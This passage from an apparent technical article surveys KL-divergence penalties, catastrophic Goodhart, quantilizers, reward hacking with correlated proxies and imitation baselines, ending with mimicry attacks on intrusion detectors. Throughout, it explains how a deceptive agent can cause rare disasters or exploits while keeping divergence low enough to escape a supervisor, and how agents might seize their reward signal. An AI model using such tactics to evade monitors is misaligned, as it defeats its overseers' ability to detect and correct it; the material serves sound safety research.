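| 100 million | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0001 | 20,002 | 0.003 |

As t grows, the average payoff grows without limit, at a rate of about 2√t, while the divergence shrinks to zero. The agent seeks larger and larger payoffs less and less often. The average increases linearly with the size of the payoff, but the divergence depends on the payoff's rarity only through a logarithm.

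The general proof works in the same way. To add about c to the mean, the agent exceeds t with probability c/t, which costs at most about

(c/t) · log(1/F(t))

where F(t) is the probability of exceeding t under the base policy. If the tail is heavy, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero. If the tail is exponential, with F(t) = e^(−t), the logarithm equals t and the cost stays near c however large t becomes.

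Kwa and colleagues prove that for light-tailed payoffs, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean payoff, which returns to its base value as the divergence goes to zero. For example, an agent limited to a divergence of 0.1 nats can raise the mean of an exponentially distributed payoff from 1 to at most 1.52.

The argument so far concerns distributions of payoffs. An agent may not be able to produce every distribution, but a language model can. Each step adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the text, so the result of an action is certain, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The model can therefore make each text more or less likely according to its reward alone, without changing anything else about its behavior, which the agent on the slippery grid could not do. Kwa and colleagues show that the trajectory divergence then equals the divergence between the payoff distributions.

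### What heavy tails mean for the true objective

Kwa and colleagues write the reward as the sum of a text's true utility and the reward model's error. Suppose the true utility is light-tailed and the error makes the reward heavy-tailed. Then the expected reward can grow without limit even as the divergence goes to zero, while the true utility cannot end up above its level under the base policy. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

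The "catastrophe" in the name is only that training achieves nothing, but the theorem applies equally to losses. If an agent's losses are heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with almost no divergence from it and an arbitrarily large expected loss.

The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends partly on how developers limit the divergence. With a fixed penalty per nat of divergence, Kwa and colleagues expect the reward and the divergence to grow together in most cases, which could still improve the true utility. They consider failure more likely if developers cap the divergence. At a fixed divergence, a model can raise its average reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its other answers get worse.

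Light-tailed errors are less of a problem, but only if they are also independent of the true utility. In that case, if the true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises it without limit. Kwa and colleagues warn that independence probably fails in practice, and that even an unbiased reward model may not be enough. In their counterexample, the reward model errs only on texts of middling utility, but its errors there vary so widely that almost all the texts with the very highest rewards are middling ones that it overrates.

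They also replaced the KL penalty with selecting results above a threshold, and found much the same division between heavy and light tails. Heavy-tailed errors can therefore also cause problems for methods that don't use KL divergence.

### Are the errors of reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Both models scored sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts were roughly normally distributed, so their tails were light. One outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens also had light tails.

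Since random samples rarely include extreme values, the researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found would be of little use to a policy meant to stay close to Llama. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But they could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so they could not rule out heavy tails.

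Light tails don't make these reward models safe to optimize. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true performance falls when training optimizes the reward too far. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because the errors depend on the true utility. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why the training method has worked well so far.

Developers can remove heavy tails by limiting the reward to a fixed range, but this only helps if extreme rewards are errors. A stock-trading agent's heavy-tailed gains and losses are real. If its developers limit its reward this way, it has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

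El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a similar conclusion about tails in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

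*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal. When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting for a higher measure still raises the goal. In a second example, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small, so selecting for a high measure drives the goal down to its minimum. For instance, if the discrepancy exceeds x with probability x⁻², the average goal falls from 1 to about 0.0001 among results where the measure exceeds 100.

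But selection this strict changes behavior a lot. Only about one in 10,000 of the base policy's results exceeds 100, so a policy that always produces such results diverges from the base policy by about 9.2 nats.

### Penalizing large likelihood ratios

A huge likelihood ratio adds little to KL divergence if it occurs rarely. Rényi divergence gives more weight to large ratios. For an order α > 1, it is

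D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ P(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)]^(α−1)

Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1 and never decreases as α grows. At infinite order, it equals the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same outcome. The table compares how likely an agent can make a one-in-a-million event if a supervisor limits each divergence to 0.1 nats.

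| What the supervisor limits to 0.1 nats | Highest possible probability of the event |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 in 84 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio | 1 in 905,000 |

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) responds to Kwa and colleagues by proposing a Rényi penalty in place of the KL penalty. It proves that limiting Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the increase in average reward, provided that the probability of the reward exceeding x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some θ > 0. Many heavy-tailed rewards meet this condition, but the tail in the t⁻² example is too heavy. Even so, a Rényi penalty on the policies in that example would grow with t. As t rises from 100 to 100 million, their Rényi divergence of order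 2 rises from 4.6 to 18.4 nats, while their KL divergence falls almost to zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it with a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one not used in training. To create heavy tails, they raised the small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of the answers. With a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score usually rose and then leveled off. The same pattern appeared when they trained with a reward model that gives high scores to some nonsensical text.

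The comparison may somewhat favor the Rényi penalties because Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty the same weight. Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi penalties restrained the model at least as strongly for the same change in behavior. They also evaluated the results with another reward model rather than with people. In the main experiment, they deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed because common reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

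Developers sometimes use a simpler method called best-of-n, which samples n answers from the base policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. No answer can become more than n times as likely as under the base policy, because it has only n chances to appear. Zhang and colleagues found that best-of-n avoids severe forms of catastrophic Goodhart for the rewards their theorem covers.

### Quantilizers

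Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed an agent, called a quantilizer, around a cap on the likelihood ratio. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the work, and Taylor presented it in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction f of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random in proportion to its base probability.

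The actions that remain become at most 1/f times as likely as before. The expected amount of any harm is therefore at most 1/f times what it is under the base distribution, even if nobody anticipated that harm, as long as the amount is never negative. Among all strategies with this guarantee, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility.

The table compares two quantilizers with the agent that raises a disaster from one in a million to 1%.

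| Policy | KL divergence from the base distribution (nats) | Probability of a one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that seeks the disaster | 0.082 | 1 in 100 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 2.30 | at most 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 4.61 | at most 1 in 10,000 |

The quantilizers have a much higher KL divergence than the agent that seeks the disaster, although they are far less likely to cause it. Most of their divergence comes from large changes in their ordinary behavior. A cap on the likelihood ratio also limits KL divergence, since KL divergence is an average of the log of that ratio and cannot exceed its largest value, but a limit on KL divergence does not cap the ratio.

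The cap limits good outcomes as well as bad ones. If a person would find the cure for a disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% of actions will find it at most once in 100,000. Lowering f raises the cap on both kinds of outcome by the same factor.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If that distribution leads to disaster 1% of the time, the top-10% quantilizer may do so 10% of the time. The cap can also grow quickly when an agent makes many decisions. If the cap is a factor of 10 for each of ten independent decisions, it is a factor of ten billion for the whole sequence. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

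In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examines when the guarantee holds if the utility function leaves something out. Carey divides true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it can only infer from human demonstrations. If the implicit reward is never positive and averages at least −k in the demonstrations, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at most k/f below its expected explicit reward. With k = 1 and f = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 10.

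This guarantee fails if the implicit reward can be arbitrarily good or bad. Large hidden benefits of some demonstrated actions may then offset large hidden harms of others and make the average look acceptable. The quantilizer may discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. Only an agent that imitates the whole range of demonstrations has a guarantee in this case.

Carey compared quantilizers with imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning in three simulated tasks where the explicit reward was misleading. In one, the agent was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. Reinforcement learning exploited the explicit reward in all three tasks and performed worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer clearly outperformed imitation only in the hopping task, using the top 1% of demonstrations. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks,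 including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the policies in the theorems.

### When a different goal is cheap to reach

An agent can reach a different goal at low divergence only if the reference policy already has some chance of reaching it, however small. Raising an event's probability from one in a trillion to 1% requires a divergence of at least 0.22 nats, but raising it from zero makes the divergence infinite. The agent must also be able to leave the rest of its behavior unchanged. This is easiest when it has full control over its trajectory, as a language model does, and harder when it depends on accidents it cannot cause.

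The agent must also be able to serve its goal by succeeding only rarely. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1% requires a divergence of 0.082 nats, but raising it to 90% requires at least 12.1 nats. Rare success is enough if each success has a very large effect, so low divergence offers the least protection against the highest-stakes outcomes.

An agent that needs to succeed only once has a further advantage. Over 1,000 runs, a loyal agent has about a 0.1% chance of causing a one-in-a-million disaster at least once. An agent that raises this chance to 1% for the whole series may add as little as 0.014 nats in total. Raising the chance to 1% in every run would add at least 82 nats, and a supervisor who knew what to look for would almost certainly detect the agent before the series ended.

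## What goes wrong when the comparison uses single actions or a learned imitation?

The examples so far used divergence over whole trajectories, measured from a policy with known probabilities. Developers who train AI systems may instead compare two policies one action at a time, and their baseline is usually a model that has learned to imitate the behavior they trust. Either practice can make the measured divergence small even when the policy departs far from that behavior.

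### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective for training a language model with human feedback. Developers maximize

expected reward − β · KL(trained policy ‖ base policy)

where β is the price of each nat of divergence. The training program usually estimates the penalty token by token, as β times the difference between the log-probabilities that the two policies give to the token. The reward typically arrives only at the end of the answer.

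According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model learned from, where the language is also known to be reasonable. The policy that maximizes the objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to

base(y) · exp(reward(y)/β)

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) builds on this result, which is the formula for Patil and colleagues' deceptive agent with reward in place of negative cost and β in place of λ. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the best policy multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by e^(1/β), which is about 7 for β = 0.5 and 22,000 for β = 0.1.

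Both problems involve keeping the same quantity low, but for different reasons. Patil and colleagues' agent keeps its divergence low so that a supervisor has little evidence against it, whereas developers keep divergence low because they hope a policy close to the base policy will behave about as well.

### How small differences add up

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by the probability of the chosen action and the probability of the state that follows. Both policies face the same environment, so the environment's probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio and only the action probabilities remain. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging over the trained policy's trajectories then gives the chain rule:

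trajectory divergence = Σₜ E[ KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π₀(· | sₜ)) ]

Here π is the trained policy, π₀ is the base policy, and E is the average over the states π reaches at step t. Penalizing the action divergence in each state therefore penalizes the whole trajectory, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes, as long as later steps count as much as earlier ones.

The total is the average divergence per step times the number of steps, so a tiny average can hide a large total. Suppose the base policy tosses a fair coin at each step and moves one place to the right on heads and one to the left on tails. The trained policy uses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.55. Each toss adds

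0.55 · log(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 · log(0.45/0.5) = 0.005 nats

| Steps | Total KL divergence (nats) | Average position with the biased coin | Standard deviation with the fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 100 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 |

After 1,000 steps, the biased walk has drifted about three standard deviations. It ends at position 100 or beyond about half the time, while a fair walk does so about once in 1,150 runs. Judging each toss separately gives almost no evidence, but the final position alone gives the full 5 nats, because the order of heads and tails contains no further information about the coin.

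The average also doesn't show where the divergence occurs. A policy that copies the base policy for 999 steps and puts all 5 nats into one decision has the same average as the biased coin. At that decision, it could always take an action that the base policy takes only 0.7% of the time.

Some developers penalize the average divergence per token. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for catalytic materials, divides each answer's divergence by its length and reports more stable training. But this lets longer answers diverge more in total for the same penalty. At 0.005 nats per token, a 100-token answer diverges by 0.5 nats in total and a 2,000-token answer by 10 nats.

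### Similar actions, different outcomes

In many environments, a slight bias in every action leads to very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets insulin doses. The true reward measures the patient's health, but the policy learned from a proxy reward that prioritized the cost of insulin. One policy chose doses only slightly lower than the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

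Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which include the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. They give later steps less weight and scale the total to 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that a proxy reward usually looks sensible because it correlates with the true reward under familiar behavior. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed normally goes with shorter commutes. But a policy trained to maximize average speed made self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a policy trained on a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

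Their main theorem limits this loss with the χ² divergence, the average of the ratio trained/base over the trained policy's state–action pairs, minus 1. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and G′ the gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) · [ G′ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

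The proof splits the standardized proxy reward into r times the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy measure can shift the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from the true reward.

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25, the square root is 0.3, so a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. A policy that raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1% has a χ² divergence of about 100, although its KL divergence is only 0.082 nats. Its proxy gain would have to exceed 6 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee any improvement.

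The theorem applies only if the trained policy visits only state–action pairs that the base policy also visits. It also doesn't always guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where a better policy is available but the right-hand side is never positive.

They also prove that no fixed penalty on action distributions can give such a guarantee in every environment. In their construction, an agent following the base policy has a 1% chance per step of permanently leaving a good state for a bad one. The trained policy raises this to 2% because the proxy wrongly rewards the bad state. The action distributions in the good state differ by only 0.004 nats, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the good state's share of the time spent in the two states falls from a half to a third. As with the coin, averaging over steps obscures the total difference. A developer who knew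 how long an action's effects would last could partly compensate with a heavier penalty.

An occupancy measure can also miss an accumulating drift if the state description omits the quantity that drifts. In the coin example, if the state doesn't include the walker's position, the occupancy measure records only the shares of heads and tails, and its divergence stays at 0.005 nats however long the walk lasts.

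### Results with different penalties

Nobody can calculate occupancy measures directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a neural network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' state–action pairs apart. A perfectly trained discriminator would output the log-likelihood ratio of each pair, which the training program can use to compute the penalty.

Experiments tested the method in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and glucose control, in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and in training a chatbot. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method, and higher is better.

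| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | as for actions | 6.86 |
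| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | as for actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training made the policy worse than the base policy in every environment. Penalties on actions prevented this but brought no real improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulations. The χ² penalty on occupancy did better than the action penalties in all four environments where the two kinds of penalty differ. It achieved most of the possible gain in glucose control but only about a tenth in the pandemic simulation.

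For chatbots, the two kinds of KL penalty are equivalent. Each token extends the text, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the actions determine the state. The equivalence fails in environments that respond unpredictably. Laidlaw and colleagues expected it to fail for language models too as developers trained them on longer conversations and tool use.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their method using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. They instead look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. In the example above, this raises the guaranteed minimum gain from 0.125 to 0.14.

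They also found that policies trained with the original method still visited state–action pairs that the base policy never visits, even though the penalty there should be infinite. The discriminator was trained too little to detect these pairs. More training made such visits much rarer, but Liu, Sun and Zheng suspect that the discriminator can still miss rare events, and they leave this problem open.

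Better estimates would not help if no penalty weight gives the right result. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) used four grid worlds to look for a weight that would rank the intended policy above both a cautious policy that had stopped learning and a policy that exploited the reward. In each environment, they tried two divergences and two ways of turning learned values into a policy, for a total of 16 combinations. In 9 of them, no weight worked in any of ten runs.

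Suppose the intended policy earns 10 points more than the cautious one at a divergence of 2, and the exploit earns 50 points more at a divergence of 4. The intended policy beats the cautious one only if the weight on the divergence penalty is below 5, but it beats the exploit only if the weight is above 20, so no weight makes it the best of the three. The penalty can separate good changes from bad ones only when the bad ones diverge enough from the baseline relative to the reward they bring.

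### Closeness to an imitation

Comparing whole trajectories still requires a good baseline. A language model's base policy learns to predict human writing, but its output can differ from what people would write. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study what happens when developers want an agent to stay close to a trusted policy but can compare it only with an imitation of that policy.

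Training the imitation makes KL(trusted ‖ base) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent ‖ base) small. The agent can still be far from the trusted policy, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two points near a third point are near each other. Suppose the trusted policy never presses a certain button, while the base policy and the agent both press it 0.5% of the time. Then KL(trusted ‖ base) is 0.005 nats and KL(agent ‖ base) is zero, but KL(agent ‖ trusted) is infinite.

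Such errors naturally result from caution. A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the trusted policy, weighting each by how well it has predicted past behavior. In an unfamiliar situation the hypotheses make different predictions, so the imitator must give some probability to actions that the trusted policy would never take. Sampling from the imitator rarely produces these actions, but an agent trained for reward can seek them out.

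### Why new events leave an opening

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, known as Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that make predictions, and a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The argument has five steps:

1. Take any event that has never happened before, such as a first opportunity to email the White House.
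2. For every hypothesis about the trusted policy, another hypothesis makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts a switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The second program needs at most Δ more bits than the first. These bits describe the event, the reward, the search for a high-reward policy and the target that the search has to reach. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
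4. Because the event has never occurred, past behavior fits both hypotheses equally well, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
5. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives a share of at least 2^(−Δ) to the switch. An agent that switches with certainty has a divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, from then on.

If Δ were 100 bits, the switch would add at most 69 nats of divergence, however long the agent runs. The biased coin's divergence reaches that level after about 14,000 tosses and keeps growing.

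The limit holds even if the people the imitator learned from would never behave this way. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events still to happen, so that the remaining ones take more bits to describe. This effect is extremely weak. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

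Whether the switch is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider agents that could earn the most reward by taking control of their reward signal and preventing people from interfering, and that are capable enough to find that strategy. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, so the theorem applies to real language models only by analogy.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make the problem worse. Moving 1% of the probability adds 0.01 to the distance whichever actions receive it, so the agent moves it all to actions that maximize the reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens even if the baseline is the trusted policy itself. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that anything impossible under the baseline remains impossible for the agent, but a cautious imitation gives almost everything some probability.

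### A language model that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the base policy. Another model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received each rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

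A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. It either stopped the agent from learning or became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy. The researchers therefore gave the agent a strict budget for the whole episode, either 10 or 20 nats.

Agents with either budget learned to favor silence, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget at the start to establish a pattern of mutual silence, after which the base policy assigned a high probability to further silence. It also changed from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent used almost all its budget trying to keep the student silent but could not do so reliably.

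GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against the base policy | 11% | 4% |
| 10-nat agent against the base policy | 15% | 29% |
| 20-nat agent against the 10-nat agent | 18% | 14% |

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from human behavior than from the model trained to imitate humans. Their estimate is an informed guess, since they didn't measure how often such conversations occur in the training data.

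Longer episodes with the same limit on total divergence allowed less divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with 20. Once the agent had switched to empty replies, continuing them added little divergence. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent exploited silence, a simple behavior that the imitation didn't rule out. But the theorem also depends on a search for high reward having a short description, and the experiment didn't test whether language models give extra probability to behavior for that reason.

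### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different baseline, a pessimistic imitator. It keeps the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. The following example has three equally plausible hypotheses.

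| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Bayesian imitator | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

If hypothesis 1 is correct, the trusted policy never takes action C, but the Bayesian imitator still assigns it a probability of 7%. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero probability, so an agent that might take C has infinite divergence from that imitator.

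The pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does, as long as the true hypothesis is among those the imitator keeps. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the trusted policy, so limiting the first to 5 nats also limits the second to 5 nats. This avoids the problem with the triangle inequality. The imitator can be made to keep the true hypothesis with any probability below 1, but a higher probability requires it to consider more hypotheses and ask for help more often.

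The agent's probability of asking for help approaches zero over time, because the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum. But nobody yet knows how to approximate the method efficiently for a large language model. Several separately trained models could stand in for the hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility. Keeping an agent close to human behavior could also prevent it from finding strategies much better than the ones people use.

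### When KL penalties help

Removing the penalty can be disastrous with an ordinary reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard reward model with a pessimistic one, trained to give low scores to the answers a reward-seeking policy would choose while still predicting human preferences. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter language model to summarize text, and a larger model judged how often these summaries were better than human-written ones.

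| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Standard | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The penalty restored performance with the standard reward model but slightly lowered it with the pessimistic one. The best policy in the table is very far from the base policy, so a large divergence does not prove that behavior has become worse.

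A penalty can also stabilize training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. When the reward came only at the end of a task, GRPO's error rose during training unless the objective included a KL penalty for diverging from the recent version of the policy that had generated the training data. But a weak penalty may not be enough. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a penalty with a weight of 0.001 did not stop the reward from falling to zero around step 900. The researchers suspect that the penalty limits the average deviation but doesn't prevent individual updates from changing the policy too sharply.

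A stronger penalty also restrains useful changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that the KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty weight to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training had been making the policy rely less on exploits that a faulty checker accepted, and the penalty pulled it back toward the base policy's mixture of correct answers and exploits.

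Many developers now omit the penalty when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and Kimi as a model whose developers kept the penalty for stability. Others change the constraint during training. The method in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) tightens it when the model's outputs get worse and relaxes it when they improve.

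Developers can also replace the imitation with the original data. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes DDRL, which penalizes KL(data ‖ trained policy). Its developers tested it with over a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations, and according to the survey, such a penalty is critical for preventing reward hacking in large-scale training. With the arguments in this order, a policy is penalized heavily for neglecting anything common in the data but, as with illusory attacks, only lightly for adding something new. A policy that follows the data 95% of the time and does something absent from the data in the other 5% incurs a penalty of only 0.05 nats.

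All these penalties need a baseline worth staying close to. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, consider tasks that lack one. Their method corrects the reward function where it gives too much reward, using preferences between the trained policy's behavior and that of a mediocre older policy. In their experiments, these preferences came from a statistical model of human choices. The older policy is used only for comparison, and the trained policy can move away from it.

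## Is a policy that stays close to expected behavior a mimic?

Biologists call an organism a mimic if it benefits from looking like something else. Computer security researchers use the same word for attackers who imitate a program's normal behavior. A policy with low KL divergence from expected behavior does something similar, but it has to match the whole distribution of whatever the observer records, while a mimic has to match only the features the observer uses.

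### Mimicry in biology

Many hoverflies have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp but no sting. Birds that have learned to avoid wasps often avoid these hoverflies too. The wasp is the model, the hoverfly is the mimic and the bird is the receiver. Biologists call the resemblance of a harmless species to a harmful one Batesian mimicry, after Henry Walter Bates, who described it in 1862 from butterflies he had collected in the Amazon.

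The hoverfly copies only the cues that birds use to recognize wasps. It has two wings instead of four and makes no venom. It gets much of the wasp's protection while using far fewer resources.

How well this works depends on how common the mimics are and how much the receiver loses by a mistake. Suppose a bird cannot tell the two insects apart, and a sting harms it as much as eating nine hoverflies benefits it. The bird then gains on average from attacking striped insects only if more than 90% of them are hoverflies. If a sting does only as much harm as one hoverfly does good, the bird gains on average if more than half are hoverflies.

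A poor resemblance can also protect a mimic. If half the striped insects are hoverflies and a sting harms the bird as much as nine meals benefit it, the bird should attack only when an insect's appearance is more than nine times as likely for a hoverfly as for a wasp. This is a likelihood-ratio test whose threshold depends on the prior odds and on how harmful each kind of error is. Attacking a real wasp corresponds to accusing a loyal agent, so a crude imitation may be enough to avoid accusation if false accusations are very harmful.

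### Mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors

An intrusion detector monitors a computer or network for signs of an attack. One influential design, by Stephanie Forrest and colleagues, records a program's system calls, its requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file. During a period without attacks, the detector collects every sequence of six consecutive calls. It then looks for later sequences that are not in this collection. Forrest's group took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells, or "self", from foreign ones.

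Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, extended the analogy to mimicry attacks, in which an intruder who has taken over a program makes it behave in a way that the detector accepts as self. They demonstrated such an attack on a published detector. One weakness they identified was that most such detectors ignored the arguments of system calls, such as file names, so opening a sensitive file looked the same as opening a harmless one. Other researchers later built detectors that also check the arguments.

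In *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, Li and Das formally describe such a detector as one that detects an intrusion only if some sequence of the chosen length never occurred in the training data. It ignores how often a sequence occurs, so it does not measure divergence. Suppose a sequence makes up one in a thousand of those in normal operation and half of those during an attack. Each independent occurrence would add about 6.2 nats of evidence to a likelihood-ratio test, but this detector would not raise an alarm. It would raise one for a harmless sequence missing from the training data, and Li and Das describe such gaps as the main cause of false alarms.

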